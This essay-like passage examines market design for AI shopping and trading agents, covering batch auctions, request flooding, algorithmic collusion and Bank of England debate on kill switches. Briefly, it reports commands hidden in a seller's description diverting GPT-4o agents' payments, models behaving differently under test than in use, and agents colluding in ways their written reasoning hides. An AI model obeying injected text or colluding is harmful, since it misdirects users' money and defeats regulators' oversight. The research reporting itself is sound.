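When the first offer is $14, the expected saving from one more quote is $3, so buying at once is a serious mistake. If each further quote costs ten cents in computing and delay, the agent should keep asking until it has an offer of about $9.10 or less. It doesn't need to contact every restaurant, and doing so would bring back the problem with long lists.

Newer models may not follow such a rule unprompted. The closest tests from autumn 2026 measure related habits rather than the effect of the order of proposals. *CAVEAT* (2026) puts shopping agents on sites designed to steer their choices. On its hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, failed 50 times. Each time, it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the request but wasn't the best available. The site decided what appeared on the first page, so the agent couldn't rely on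 it as a fair sample that would justify stopping early.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in simulated trading, the first offer posted pulled later offers towards it, even those from agents on the other side of the market, who had no need to match it. An early seller might therefore influence the price even if the buyer's agent waits for other offers.

### Holding every offer until a deadline

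The platform could instead collect all offers for a request and pass them on together, as in a frequent batch auction. With a ten-second deadline, an offer Rosa sends after one second and an offer Pepe sends after three would reach the customer's agent at the same time.

A deadline works better here than on a stock exchange, where news can arrive just before an auction closes. A customer's request reaches every seller at the start of the interval, so responding faster gives no advantage if the deadline is longer than the slowest serious seller's response time. A customer ordering dinner can easily wait ten seconds, but a contractor may need a day to estimate the cost of a new roof.

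An agent that sees several offers still has to compare them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotels shown side by side, and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small or weak models took the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features, although a few barely reacted to price. These results suggest that many models can weigh offers when they have them all at once.

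Some preference for the first option remains even then. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found it in shopping agents that could see both products, and they point out that the platform controls the order. A platform should therefore shuffle the offers. The two remedies combine as follows in the restaurant example:

| | Platform passes on each offer at once | Platform holds offers and shuffles them |
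|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the first offer it sees | Speed wins, and price hardly matters | Sales are random, so neither speed nor a low price helps |
| Agent compares offers | Price matters if the agent waits long enough | Price matters and speed doesn't |

The deadline ends spending on speed, but the price stays at $14 if the agent is undiscerning. A patient agent protects its own customer without a deadline, but customers with worse agents still reward speed. Bansal and colleagues did not test either remedy.

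Early offers also have to stay secret until the deadline. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026), which studies the auctions for Ethereum's blocks, explains that fast bidders can use their advantage only if they learn something about other bids before the close. If Rosa could see Pepe's $10 offer in the last half-second, she could offer $9.99. Pepe would need a faster system to reply, and the race would start again. Secrecy would also keep the first offer from influencing later ones. However, the paper warns that an auctioneer who has promised secrecy may later gain by leaking bids to the fastest bidders.

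Sellers who can't profit from speed may spend more on persuasion. Buecheler and colleagues added a single sentence promoting a product, such as a claim about how many customers had chosen it, and measured how much its price could rise before agents stopped preferring it. With each of six kinds of wording, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the value of the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. At the upper end, Pepe could add about $2 to a $10 meal. Cruder methods also worked in Magentic Marketplace, where commands hidden in a business's description diverted every payment by agents running GPT-4o, though agents running Sonnet 4 resisted all such attempts.

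### When everyone's agent asks everyone

So far the sellers have had enough meals for everybody. When many agents compete for a few places, a customer whose agent holds out for a better offer can miss out, and contacting more sellers takes up their time.

Suppose 20 customers need a plumber, and each of ten plumbers can answer five requests a day. If every customer writes to the two most suitable plumbers, and the requests are evenly spread, each plumber gets four and answers them all. If every customer's agent writes to all ten, each plumber gets 20 requests and can answer only a quarter of them. A customer still receives 2.5 answers on average, but has only a 25% chance of hearing from the most suitable plumber. A customer who still writes to just two plumbers has a 56% chance of hearing from neither, so she will probably tell her agent to write to all ten too.

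Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a larger simulation of this problem. Each customer weights six contractor qualities by importance, with the weights adding up to 1. A match is worth the weighted sum of the contractor's qualities minus the cost of searching. Some jobs, such as hanging a television, are easy to describe on a form, while others, such as repairing a historic staircase, are not.

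On a small scale, language models improved matches because they captured customers' wishes from free-text descriptions better than standard forms did. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%.

Those figures imply that contractors sent fewer answers in total, down from 48 for every 100 original requests to ten for the 500 that replaced them. If they had kept answering as many as before, the response rate would have fallen to about 10%, not 2%. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how the simulation represents the burden of handling requests, and real contractors might cope better, for example by using their own agents to sort requests.

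Shahidi and colleagues describe the same effect in hiring. AI-written cover letters make it easier to apply for jobs, so each applicant sends more applications. Employers then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. A good letter is also weaker evidence that the applicant wants the job, because writing one now takes less effort. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.

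### Charging for requests

Adding prices recovered most of the lost welfare in Strange Loop Canon's simulation. Customers could show how much they wanted a contractor by how much they would pay, so agents no longer had to write to everyone. If 1,000 customers each contact 1,000 contractors, they send a million messages. A market where each participant posts one price needs about 2,000. But willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the contractor may go to the richest customer rather than the one with the most urgent leak.

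Charging for each request is a simpler remedy. Shahidi and colleagues point to Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and introduced a way for sites to charge AI agents for reading their pages. They expect social media platforms to consider a fee per post for similar reasons. Base raised its minimum fees on the same reasoning, and spam there fell.

However, such charges work against the remedy for hasty buying. In the restaurant example, an agent that pays ten cents for each quote should hold out for $9.10. If each quote costs $1, the agent should accept anything up to about $11.46 under the same rule. Restaurants can then charge more, because customers compare fewer of them. A fee should therefore be close to the seller's cost of handling a request, and no higher.

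A platform can also reduce the number of requests by choosing a few suitable sellers itself. Strange Loop Canon found that this kind of central matching beat individual search when each message took a lot of attention. Bansal and colleagues' agents likewise did best with a list of three good matches. But customers would have to trust the platform to choose in their interest.

For jobs and similar matches, Shahidi and colleagues suggest wider use of deferred acceptance, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants rank employers, and employers rank applicants. The algorithm proposes each applicant to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number it has room for, and rejects the rest, who go on to their next choice. An employer can later replace someone it has kept with an applicant it ranks higher. Nothing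 is final until the rejections stop, so being early doesn't help. Few markets use the method because ranking hundreds of options is tedious for people, but an AI agent could do it from a short description of what its principal wants.

Fees are least suitable for public services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* lists 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where AI may have caused a surge in demand, mostly because language models make text so easy to produce. A fee for benefit applications would keep out some of the people who need benefits most.

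### Avoiding the same road

Agents can also overcrowd one option while another is nearly empty. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added a one-sentence warning that others might follow a tip recommending one road, most of the agents avoided that road and crowded the other. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

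These were correlated agents, which received the same warning and drew the same conclusion from it. Using a variety of models doesn't always help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that variety made overloads more frequent when a shared resource was scarce. Its agents had to decide whether to use the resource without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it. The agents in both experiments had to guess what the others would do, whereas drivers who can reserve a slot at a charging station don't have to.

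## Batch clearing tested with AI traders

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested batch clearing in a simulated market where AI agents trade for people. They pre-registered the study, writing down their hypotheses and measures before running it, so they could not pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

### Sixty contracts and twelve days

The simulation is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance of the event. Each simulated world has up to 60 contracts, all on whether a certain dataset will come out by day 12. About three independent pieces of evidence per contract appear over the 12 days. Other outlets repeat each piece about twice, which adds no information.

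Of the thirty participants, ten use a strong agent, which ignores repeated evidence and combines the rest with anything its principal privately knows. Ten use a weak agent, which counts repeats as new evidence and sometimes misreads the evidence. The last ten are slow traders, who don't see the public evidence and trade in only 30% of the steps. Each participant has a private hint about each of roughly three in ten contracts.

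An automated market maker takes the other side of every trade and raises its price as people buy. The agents act before the slow traders in every step under continuous trading, whereas all the orders in a step trade at one price under batch clearing.

Chen and colleagues score the whole market with an objective, J:

J = total improvement in the accuracy of prices − 0.5 × number of contracts settled wrongly

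They measure accuracy by the squared gap between the price and the outcome. Suppose a contract on whether a dataset will come out starts at 50 cents and ends at 80 cents, and the dataset does come out. The squared gap falls from 0.25 to 0.04, which adds 0.21 to J.

### What batching did for slow traders

In the first test, formulas played all 30 participants. These are the averages over 40 worlds that the researchers had not used for tuning:

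| | Continuous trading | Batch clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of slow traders | −3.4 | +9.2 |
| Market objective J | 2.53 | 4.69 |

A simplified example shows how the rule can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a contract is really worth 70 cents, and the market maker starts at 50 and adds one cent for every contract sold. Agents buy 20 contracts, and a slow trader then buys five:

| | Agents pay, on average | Slow trader pays, on average | Slow trader's result |
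|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | 60 cents | 72.5 cents | loses 12.5 cents |
| Batch clearing | 62.5 cents | 62.5 cents | gains 37.5 cents |

The slow trader gains 50 cents, and the agents' profit falls by the same amount. Ann and Ben faced the same problem in the Ethereum pool, where whoever bought second paid more.

That part of the result is a transfer, but prices also became more accurate. One plausible reason is that slow traders, who haven't seen the public evidence, no longer pull the price away from it by trading last in each step.

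In the paper's headline result, designing all parts of the market together raised J by 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69. These parts included the search for evidence, the market maker's subsidy and the checking of outcomes. J was only 2.53 under continuous trading, so nearly all of the gain appears to come from batch clearing. The researchers had expected the gain to come from evidence making the checks more useful, but they report that this prediction failed.

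When only agents traded, batching made no difference, probably because no group was always last. Batching could still be useful among AI agents in markets with speed races. This simulation had no such race, because a formula provided the liquidity and nobody could buy speed.

### Six worlds with Claude

The second test replaced the formulas for reading evidence with two of Anthropic's language models. Claude Sonnet played the strong agent and Claude Haiku 4.5 the weak one. The researchers turned the evidence for 180 contracts in six worlds into 481 short news items and 992 repeats. Each model read the news with and without the repeats and gave a probability for each of the 12 days. The news without repeats corresponds to paying the market's news monitor only for new evidence, and the news with repeats corresponds to paying it for every report.

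| Change after a switch to batch clearing | Without repeats | With repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Market objective J | +1.09 ± 0.27 | +1.03 ± 0.38 |
| Worlds in which J rose | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Profit of slow traders | −0.83 ± 0.63 | −0.72 ± 0.42 |

Prices improved again, but slow traders no longer benefited. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's beliefs being more moderate than the formulas', which meant the agents didn't move prices far before the slow traders arrived. If the agents in the example above bought only four contracts instead of 20, batching would save the slow trader two cents per contract instead of ten. This explains why the benefit shrank, but not why it became slightly negative.

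If batching had no effect on J, the chance of J rising in all six worlds would be 1 in 64, so the first column is unlikely to be due to luck. The chance of a rise in five or more of the six worlds would be 11%, so that result is much weaker evidence. The slow traders' losses are not much larger than their margins of error, so we can't conclude from six worlds that batching harmed them. But a benefit as large as the earlier 12.6 would probably have been visible. The researchers call this part a pilot and stress that they chose every parameter themselves.

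The main limitation is that Claude never placed an order, and using more worlds would not fix this. The researchers collected its probabilities once and used the same ones under both trading rules. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the agents could not react to the rule by thinking less in order to act sooner, or by learning to bid less against each other. Either reaction could change what batching achieves.

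Batching also did not eliminate the earnings gap between principals whose agents used different models. When the monitor's pay depended on new evidence, principals with a Sonnet agent earned more than those with a Haiku agent in all six worlds, under both trading rules. People may not notice such a gap. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, in which a Haiku agent sold a bike for $38 and an Opus agent sold the same bike for $65. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

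### A faster answer is often a worse one

A language model usually reasons by writing text before it answers. To answer sooner, it has to write less, run on better hardware or be replaced by a smaller or simplified model. Better hardware is the only one of these that, like a faster cable, saves time without making the decision worse.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, measured this trade-off in a trading simulation. It used one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, and gave agents that answered sooner a better price. The agents ran on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The researchers also stored some models' numbers with fewer digits, which makes a model faster but less accurate:

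| Model | Response time, milliseconds | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Large, full precision | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| Large, reduced precision | 801 | 23.1% |
| Large, reduced a little further | 713 | 26.5% |
| Large, reduced much further | 623 | 12.9% |
| Small, full precision | 619 | −3.3% |
| Small, reduced precision | 394 | −12.9% |

An intermediate speed setting performed best. Making the small model faster than its full-precision version increased its losses. This pattern is more useful than the returns themselves, which are far too high to expect in a real market. The test covered one day and two shares, so it is weak evidence about trading in general.

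The gap between models is wider in games. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested models on 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Tetris and Snake. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model, while Jev is a fast model that only scores a list of possible actions. When the game paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games. These are some of the scores, out of 100, when the game kept running:

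| Model | Average response time, seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 | 2.44 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 5.95 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.62 |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.51 |
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 | 7.42 |

The fastest model was again not the best. A batch auction resembles the paused game because nothing trades until the interval ends.

Ready-made trading agents can be much slower than any of these. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 systems built on language models and found that the widely used TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to decide. Conventional algorithmic trading takes less than a tenth of a second. In a trading benchmark described in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), tighter time limits reduced the average return from 42.3% to 33.0% and the share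 of orders filled from 88% to 72%.

Agents can learn how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two games that kept running while the agents thought. On tasks like those in training, the agents earned 33% more reward than the best alternative without such training. By the same logic, an agent trained in a market that rewards speed would learn to reason less whenever winning the race earned more than making a better decision. Chen and colleagues' title refers to how a market's rules influence what agents learn.

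Speed can hurt even simple programs that don't reason. In *TOO FAST TOO FURIOUS*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues (2012) found that markets of people and trading agents became more efficient when the agents slowed down. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) had students trade with programs that acted about once a second or once every five seconds. When six programs sold to six students, the slow programs captured 43% of the possible gains from trade. The fast ones captured only 14% because they lowered their prices too quickly. However, fast programs did beat human buyers when each side of the market had as many people as programs.

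### How long agents need before an auction closes

With these response times, the earlier formula for the share of news that a faster trader can exploit gives very long batch intervals:

| Faster and slower trader | Difference | Interval that limits the share to 10% | Interval that limits it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' best and slowest large models | 0.59 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
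| Jev and GPT-6.1-sol | 18.45 seconds | 3 minutes | 31 minutes |
| A conventional algorithm and TradingAgents | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The last interval is longer than New York's regular trading day. But an auction can make careful reasoning worthwhile without making speed worthless. Suppose an agent can answer after one second and be right 60% of the time, or after 20 seconds and be right 80% of the time. It gains $1 when it is right and loses $1 when it is wrong, so the quick answer is worth 20 cents on average and the careful one 60 cents. In a continuous market, a quick rival takes the trade before the careful agent has finished.

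In a batch auction, an answer that takes t seconds is in time for a fraction 1 − t/T of the news, where T is the length of the interval. If late answers earn nothing and other traders' bids are ignored, the average profits in cents are:

| Interval | Quick answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 19.2 | 12.0 |
| 30 seconds | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| 1 minute | 19.7 | 40.0 |
| 5 minutes | 19.9 | 56.0 |

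Careful reasoning becomes more profitable when batches clear about every 30 seconds, close to the interval Taiwan used in early 2010. Limiting Jev's advantage to 1% would take a much longer interval of half an hour.

The agent can also use both answers, because traders may replace their orders until the auction closes. It sends the quick answer after one second and corrects it if it finishes reasoning in time. With a one-minute interval, this raises its average profit to 46 cents. In a continuous market, the quick order may trade before the agent can correct it.

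Some of the reasoning can happen before any news arrives. Between games, Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures and write instructions for it. Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in play. A trading firm could have a slow model write instructions overnight for a fast one. Firms would then lose less by acting quickly on routine news, and a shorter batch interval might be enough. Preparation helps less with unexpected announcements, which is when careful reading is most useful.

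### When bidders hold back

A longer interval gives agents time to think, but it doesn't guarantee that they will compete. In the batch auction for Firm A's stale offer, A lost nothing because B and C bid the price up to $10.10. If both had bid $10.02 instead, each would have bought 50 shares worth $10.10 apiece and made $4. A would have lost $8, nearly as much as the $9 it lost in the continuous order book.

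Either firm could earn more once by bidding $10.03 and taking all 100 shares, for a profit of up to $7. The low bids can last only if the firms avoid outbidding each other, for example because each expects the other to retaliate next time. Economists call this tacit collusion, which requires no agreement or communication.

The best-known evidence that software can learn to collude comes from a 2020 study of simulated sellers by Emilio Calvano and his co-authors. The sellers used Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each possible action is, usually takes the best one and sometimes tries another at random. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment and forced one seller to cut its price. Its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller ended up worse off than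 if it had not cut.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found something similar among simulated traders with private information. The traders learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have under competition, according to Goldstein's slides on the European Central Bank's website. When prices contained little random noise, the traders learned to punish anyone who traded too aggressively.

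In noisy markets, the algorithms traded less aggressively even without any threat of punishment. An aggressive order that is profitable on average may lose money the first few times by bad luck. The algorithm then stops using it and so never corrects its estimate. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all trade cautiously. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, liquidity fell and prices revealed less information.

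### Do language models collude?

Language models learn differently, and the evidence about them is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers run by language models that valued future profits set these prices, compared with the competitive level:

| Number of sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, coordination broke down because the program couldn't interpret the language model's signals. If the same holds for bidding, batching is safer with five independent bidders than with two or three. In London, six firms won more than 80% of the races, but some of them may have skipped any given race.

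High prices can arise without collusion. Tran and Yu made copies of a running market, forced an agent to deviate in one copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two. None of the language models that traded punished the deviation without being told to. Among nine models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished it, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Most of the other suspicious results came from crude rules of thumb, such as basing prices on the size of the currency unit. GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level.

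Further training can accidentally produce something closer to a cartel. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to match the cuts. Copies of that model then kept prices high when they competed against each other, though nobody had trained them to collude. In four of nine training runs, a copy that cut its price by 10% lost money because the other copy cut its price too. Firms that use the same trained model could therefore end up with high prices that none of them intended.

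Agents may also compete badly even when they don't benefit from it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* put 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a continuous market. Agents running GPT-5.4 mostly improved their offers one cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they had traded. They achieved only 36% to 67% of the possible gains, while agents running the smaller GPT-5.4 mini achieved 91%. A batch auction with secret orders would at least prevent this haggling, because agents couldn't see each other's offers.

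*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In its simulation, prices followed the underlying value more closely as more traders ran on language models. But the market maker's spread was fixed at 0.5%, so the simulation shows that the agents recognised wrong prices, not that they would bid away the profit from them.

### The price that a winner pays

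The rules of an auction can make learning agents compete harder. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid. Rational bidders in a single auction would bid 0.95 in both. After a million auctions, these were the average prices:

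| Auction | Average price |
|---|---|
| First-price | 0.24 |
| Second-price | 0.95 |

If both programs bid 0.30 in the first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one then tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65, while the other starts to lose and tries different bids. If the other also settles on 0.35, each earns only 0.325 on average. Both still have higher earnings recorded for 0.30, so they tend to drift back to it. In a second-price auction, a winner saves nothing by lowering its own bid, so the programs have much less reason to return to low bids.

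Banchio and Skrzypacz also restored competition in the first-price auction by giving the programs the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing against a rival's bid of 0.35, so it stops returning to 0.30. Tran and Yu report that the timid trading in noisy markets also disappears when algorithms can update their estimates for actions they did not take.

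A batch auction already publishes its price, which gives losing bidders much of this information. The pricing rule may matter too. Suppose B bids $10.10 for A's 100 shares and C bids $10.02. Any price above $10.02 and up to $10.10 would match demand to supply, so the exchange has to choose one. If it chooses $10.10, B pays its own bid, as in a first-price auction. If it chooses a price just above $10.02, B pays roughly what C offered, as in a second-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested prices between the two bids and found that competition became more common as the price moved towards the losing bid. Their result suggests that the exchange should choose the lower end of the range when buyers compete for too few shares, and the upper end when sellers compete for too few buyers.

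This extrapolates from a very simple auction with two bidders. In the original study, adding a third bidder raised first-price revenue but did not end the collusion. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) notes that the advantage of second-price auctions rests entirely on Q-learning experiments and may not hold for other algorithms. Publishing prices could even help more sophisticated agents collude, because they could see when a rival has stopped colluding.

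An exchange that adopted batching would therefore need to check how its traders bid. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market. It also warns that reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. Tran and Yu found that several pricing agents wrote about price wars but never started one. To use their test, an exchange would have to run its traders' agents in a copy of the market, make one outbid the others, and see how the rest respond.

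## The Bank of England on emergency stops for AI trading agents

A trading halt may achieve little if AI agents that share a model place the same orders when trading resumes. On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked at a central bankers' forum in Portugal whether markets need a separate kind of emergency stop for AI agents.

Breeden argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI agents could make prices swing more in a crisis if they respond in the same way to the same triggers. She expects finance to run more autonomously, at greater scale and speed, and thinks it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person involved in every action an agent takes.

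Conventional algorithms already trade without anyone approving each trade. Firms test them beforehand, monitor them while they run and stop them if something goes wrong. Testing works less well for an agent that chooses its own strategy, and Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations of markets with AI agents. The project, Logos, looks for design features that lead agents to herd. Breeden did not propose a rule, but she said this work could also explore whether markets are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches are needed. These guardrails would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty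 AI models caused a meltdown.

The journalist Seers (2026) listed these guardrails among the measures under consideration and described the speech as a change for the Bank, which had for years called existing rules sufficient. That account is fair, but Breeden did not say who would operate a stop, what would trigger it or whether it would apply to all traders or only to AI agents.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised similar concerns earlier. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed how AI models used by trading firms could harm financial stability. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he wanted trading algorithms to have internal limits and human overseers with a kill switch, and said heads of trading would be responsible for failures. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk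 from AI in markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). An emergency stop is a poor remedy for collusion, which can continue for months without a sudden price move. A stop could also reduce liquidity if the agents it halts are the ones posting offers.

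### Few agents with broad powers

AI agents do not yet have much freedom in finance. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of British financial firms, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these results:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
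|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers many kinds of financial business, so the 22% doesn't mean that a fifth of trading firms let agents trade. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November that agents still had a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on most. It wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

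Machine-learning models are more common in narrower roles. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Such an algorithm might only decide how to split up an order that a person has chosen.

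Other risks also seem more urgent to central bankers. Breeden's most immediate worry was cyberattacks. In November, Boris Vujčić of the European Central Bank pointed to cyber threats, changes in how AI companies raise money and dependence on a few technology providers. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that agents could speed up bank runs and was concerned about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data.

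A detailed rule written now could easily target the wrong behaviour because there are so few autonomous agents to observe. But regulators have usually designed halts after a crash, and Chinese and American exchanges both had to abandon halt thresholds that were too close together. Simulations are a less disruptive way to find such mistakes. The Bank may also have less time than the survey suggests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and interacting groups.

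Parliament's Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. In April, before the speech, Breeden rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank has started research and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, but it has not set a date for deciding on an emergency stop.

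### The kill switches that firms already have

Trading algorithms are already regulated. European Union rules in force since 2018 require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. The firm must also test its algorithms, limit the size and price of their orders, and monitor them in real time. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, the firm's system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Exchanges must be able to halt trading and cancel a member's orders. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

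American rules put more of the duty on brokers. The SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. For futures, the CFTC sets broad principles and leaves the details to exchanges.

None of these rules exempts an algorithm because it runs on a learned model. They suit accidents like the one at Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after its faulty software sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. A working kill switch, used by someone who understood the problem, could have prevented most of the loss.

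Breeden's concern is harder to address this way, because many firms' agents could sell at the same time while each works as its owner intended. Each firm would check its own agent, find no fault and not use the switch. The high-frequency traders of May 2010 also followed their usual pattern during the crash. The global Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for the responsible use of AI, but these too mainly concern how a single firm tests and manages its models.

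### Programs that learn to leave

Whether agents would act alike depends partly on how they learn. In a study that appeared in the ECB's research bulletin, Anand and colleagues had AI agents play investors in a mutual fund. Each agent can withdraw its money for a small, certain return or leave it in, which pays more if the fund survives but may pay nothing if it fails. A weak fund fails whatever the investors do, a strong one survives even if they all withdraw, and one in between survives only if enough of them stay.

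The researchers compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, with language models, which reason from a written description. All the Q-learning programs took their money out, even when the fund was strong. The language models never left a strong fund, but their choices were unpredictable when the fund was neither strong nor weak.

The cause is the same early bad luck that made the simulated traders in Goldstein's research too cautious. Suppose staying pays $2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, while leaving always pays $1. Staying is worth $1.80 on average, but a program that gets nothing on its first few tries may leave every time from then on. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Caution raised the profits of Goldstein's traders, but it left all the fund's investors worse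 off.

Language models had a different difficulty, which was predicting each other's actions. When a fund survives only if enough investors stay, each investor does best by doing what the others do, and economic theory doesn't determine whether they will stay or leave. Identical models with identical instructions therefore made different predictions about each other. When each model received its own imprecise information about the fund, their predictions became more similar and they took the same action. The Q-learning programs did not respond to this information.

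Agents can therefore act differently despite sharing a model, or alike despite having separate information, so a regulator who counts the models in use may misjudge how correlated the agents are. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, by contrast, one shared warning was enough to send most agents the same way.

Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may help curb excessive withdrawals. A pause alone would not change a Q-learning program's estimates, so the program would probably leave the fund as soon as the pause ended. Language models might respond better if the fund used the pause to publish information about its condition.

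### Wealth managers that share a risk rule

The fund experiment has no market price for agents to push down. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market with prices that agents can move. Its AI agents manage savings for private clients by trading 20 large American shares. Price changes come from historical returns between 1990 and 2022, plus the effect of the agents' own trades.

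Every day, each agent runs an automatic risk check. Half the agents keep the volatility of the client's portfolio below a target by multiplying the planned holding of shares by

min(1, target volatility / estimated volatility)

Suppose a client normally keeps 60% of her money in shares, with a volatility target of 12%. If her portfolio's estimated volatility rises from 12% to 18%, the agent cuts her shares by a third, to 40% of her money. This is reasonable for her, but all agents with the same formula and data make a similar cut on the same day. Three in ten agents also have a loss rule, which halves a client's shares after her portfolio falls 15% from its peak.

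These sales lower prices, and the lower prices can cause more sales. If each 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to lower the price by another κ percent, the total fall is

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ)

In a simple version of the model, κ = π · ε · α · λ/D. Here α is the agents' share of the market, π the fraction of their money that follows the rule, ε how much that money sells for a given fall, and λ/D how far a sale of a given size moves the price. The multiplier grows quickly as κ approaches 1:

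| κ | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 20% |

The full simulation never came close to the bottom of this table. Doubling the size of a sale in the simulation moves the price only about 1.4 times as far, so a cascade weakens as it grows. Kohli also tried a version without this weakening effect, in which every agent followed the risk rules and agents held up to 20% of the market. The estimated κ still reached only 0.06, enough to turn a 1% fall into a 1.06% fall. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from agents selling together in response to the same outside event, and much less from agents reacting to each other's sales.

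That harm was still considerable. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents with 5% of the market pushed the index down by at least 1.41%, and agents with 15% pushed it down by at least 2.16%. Agents caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much of this downward pressure as older automated advisers that had the same opinions but checked each client once a month, on staggered dates.

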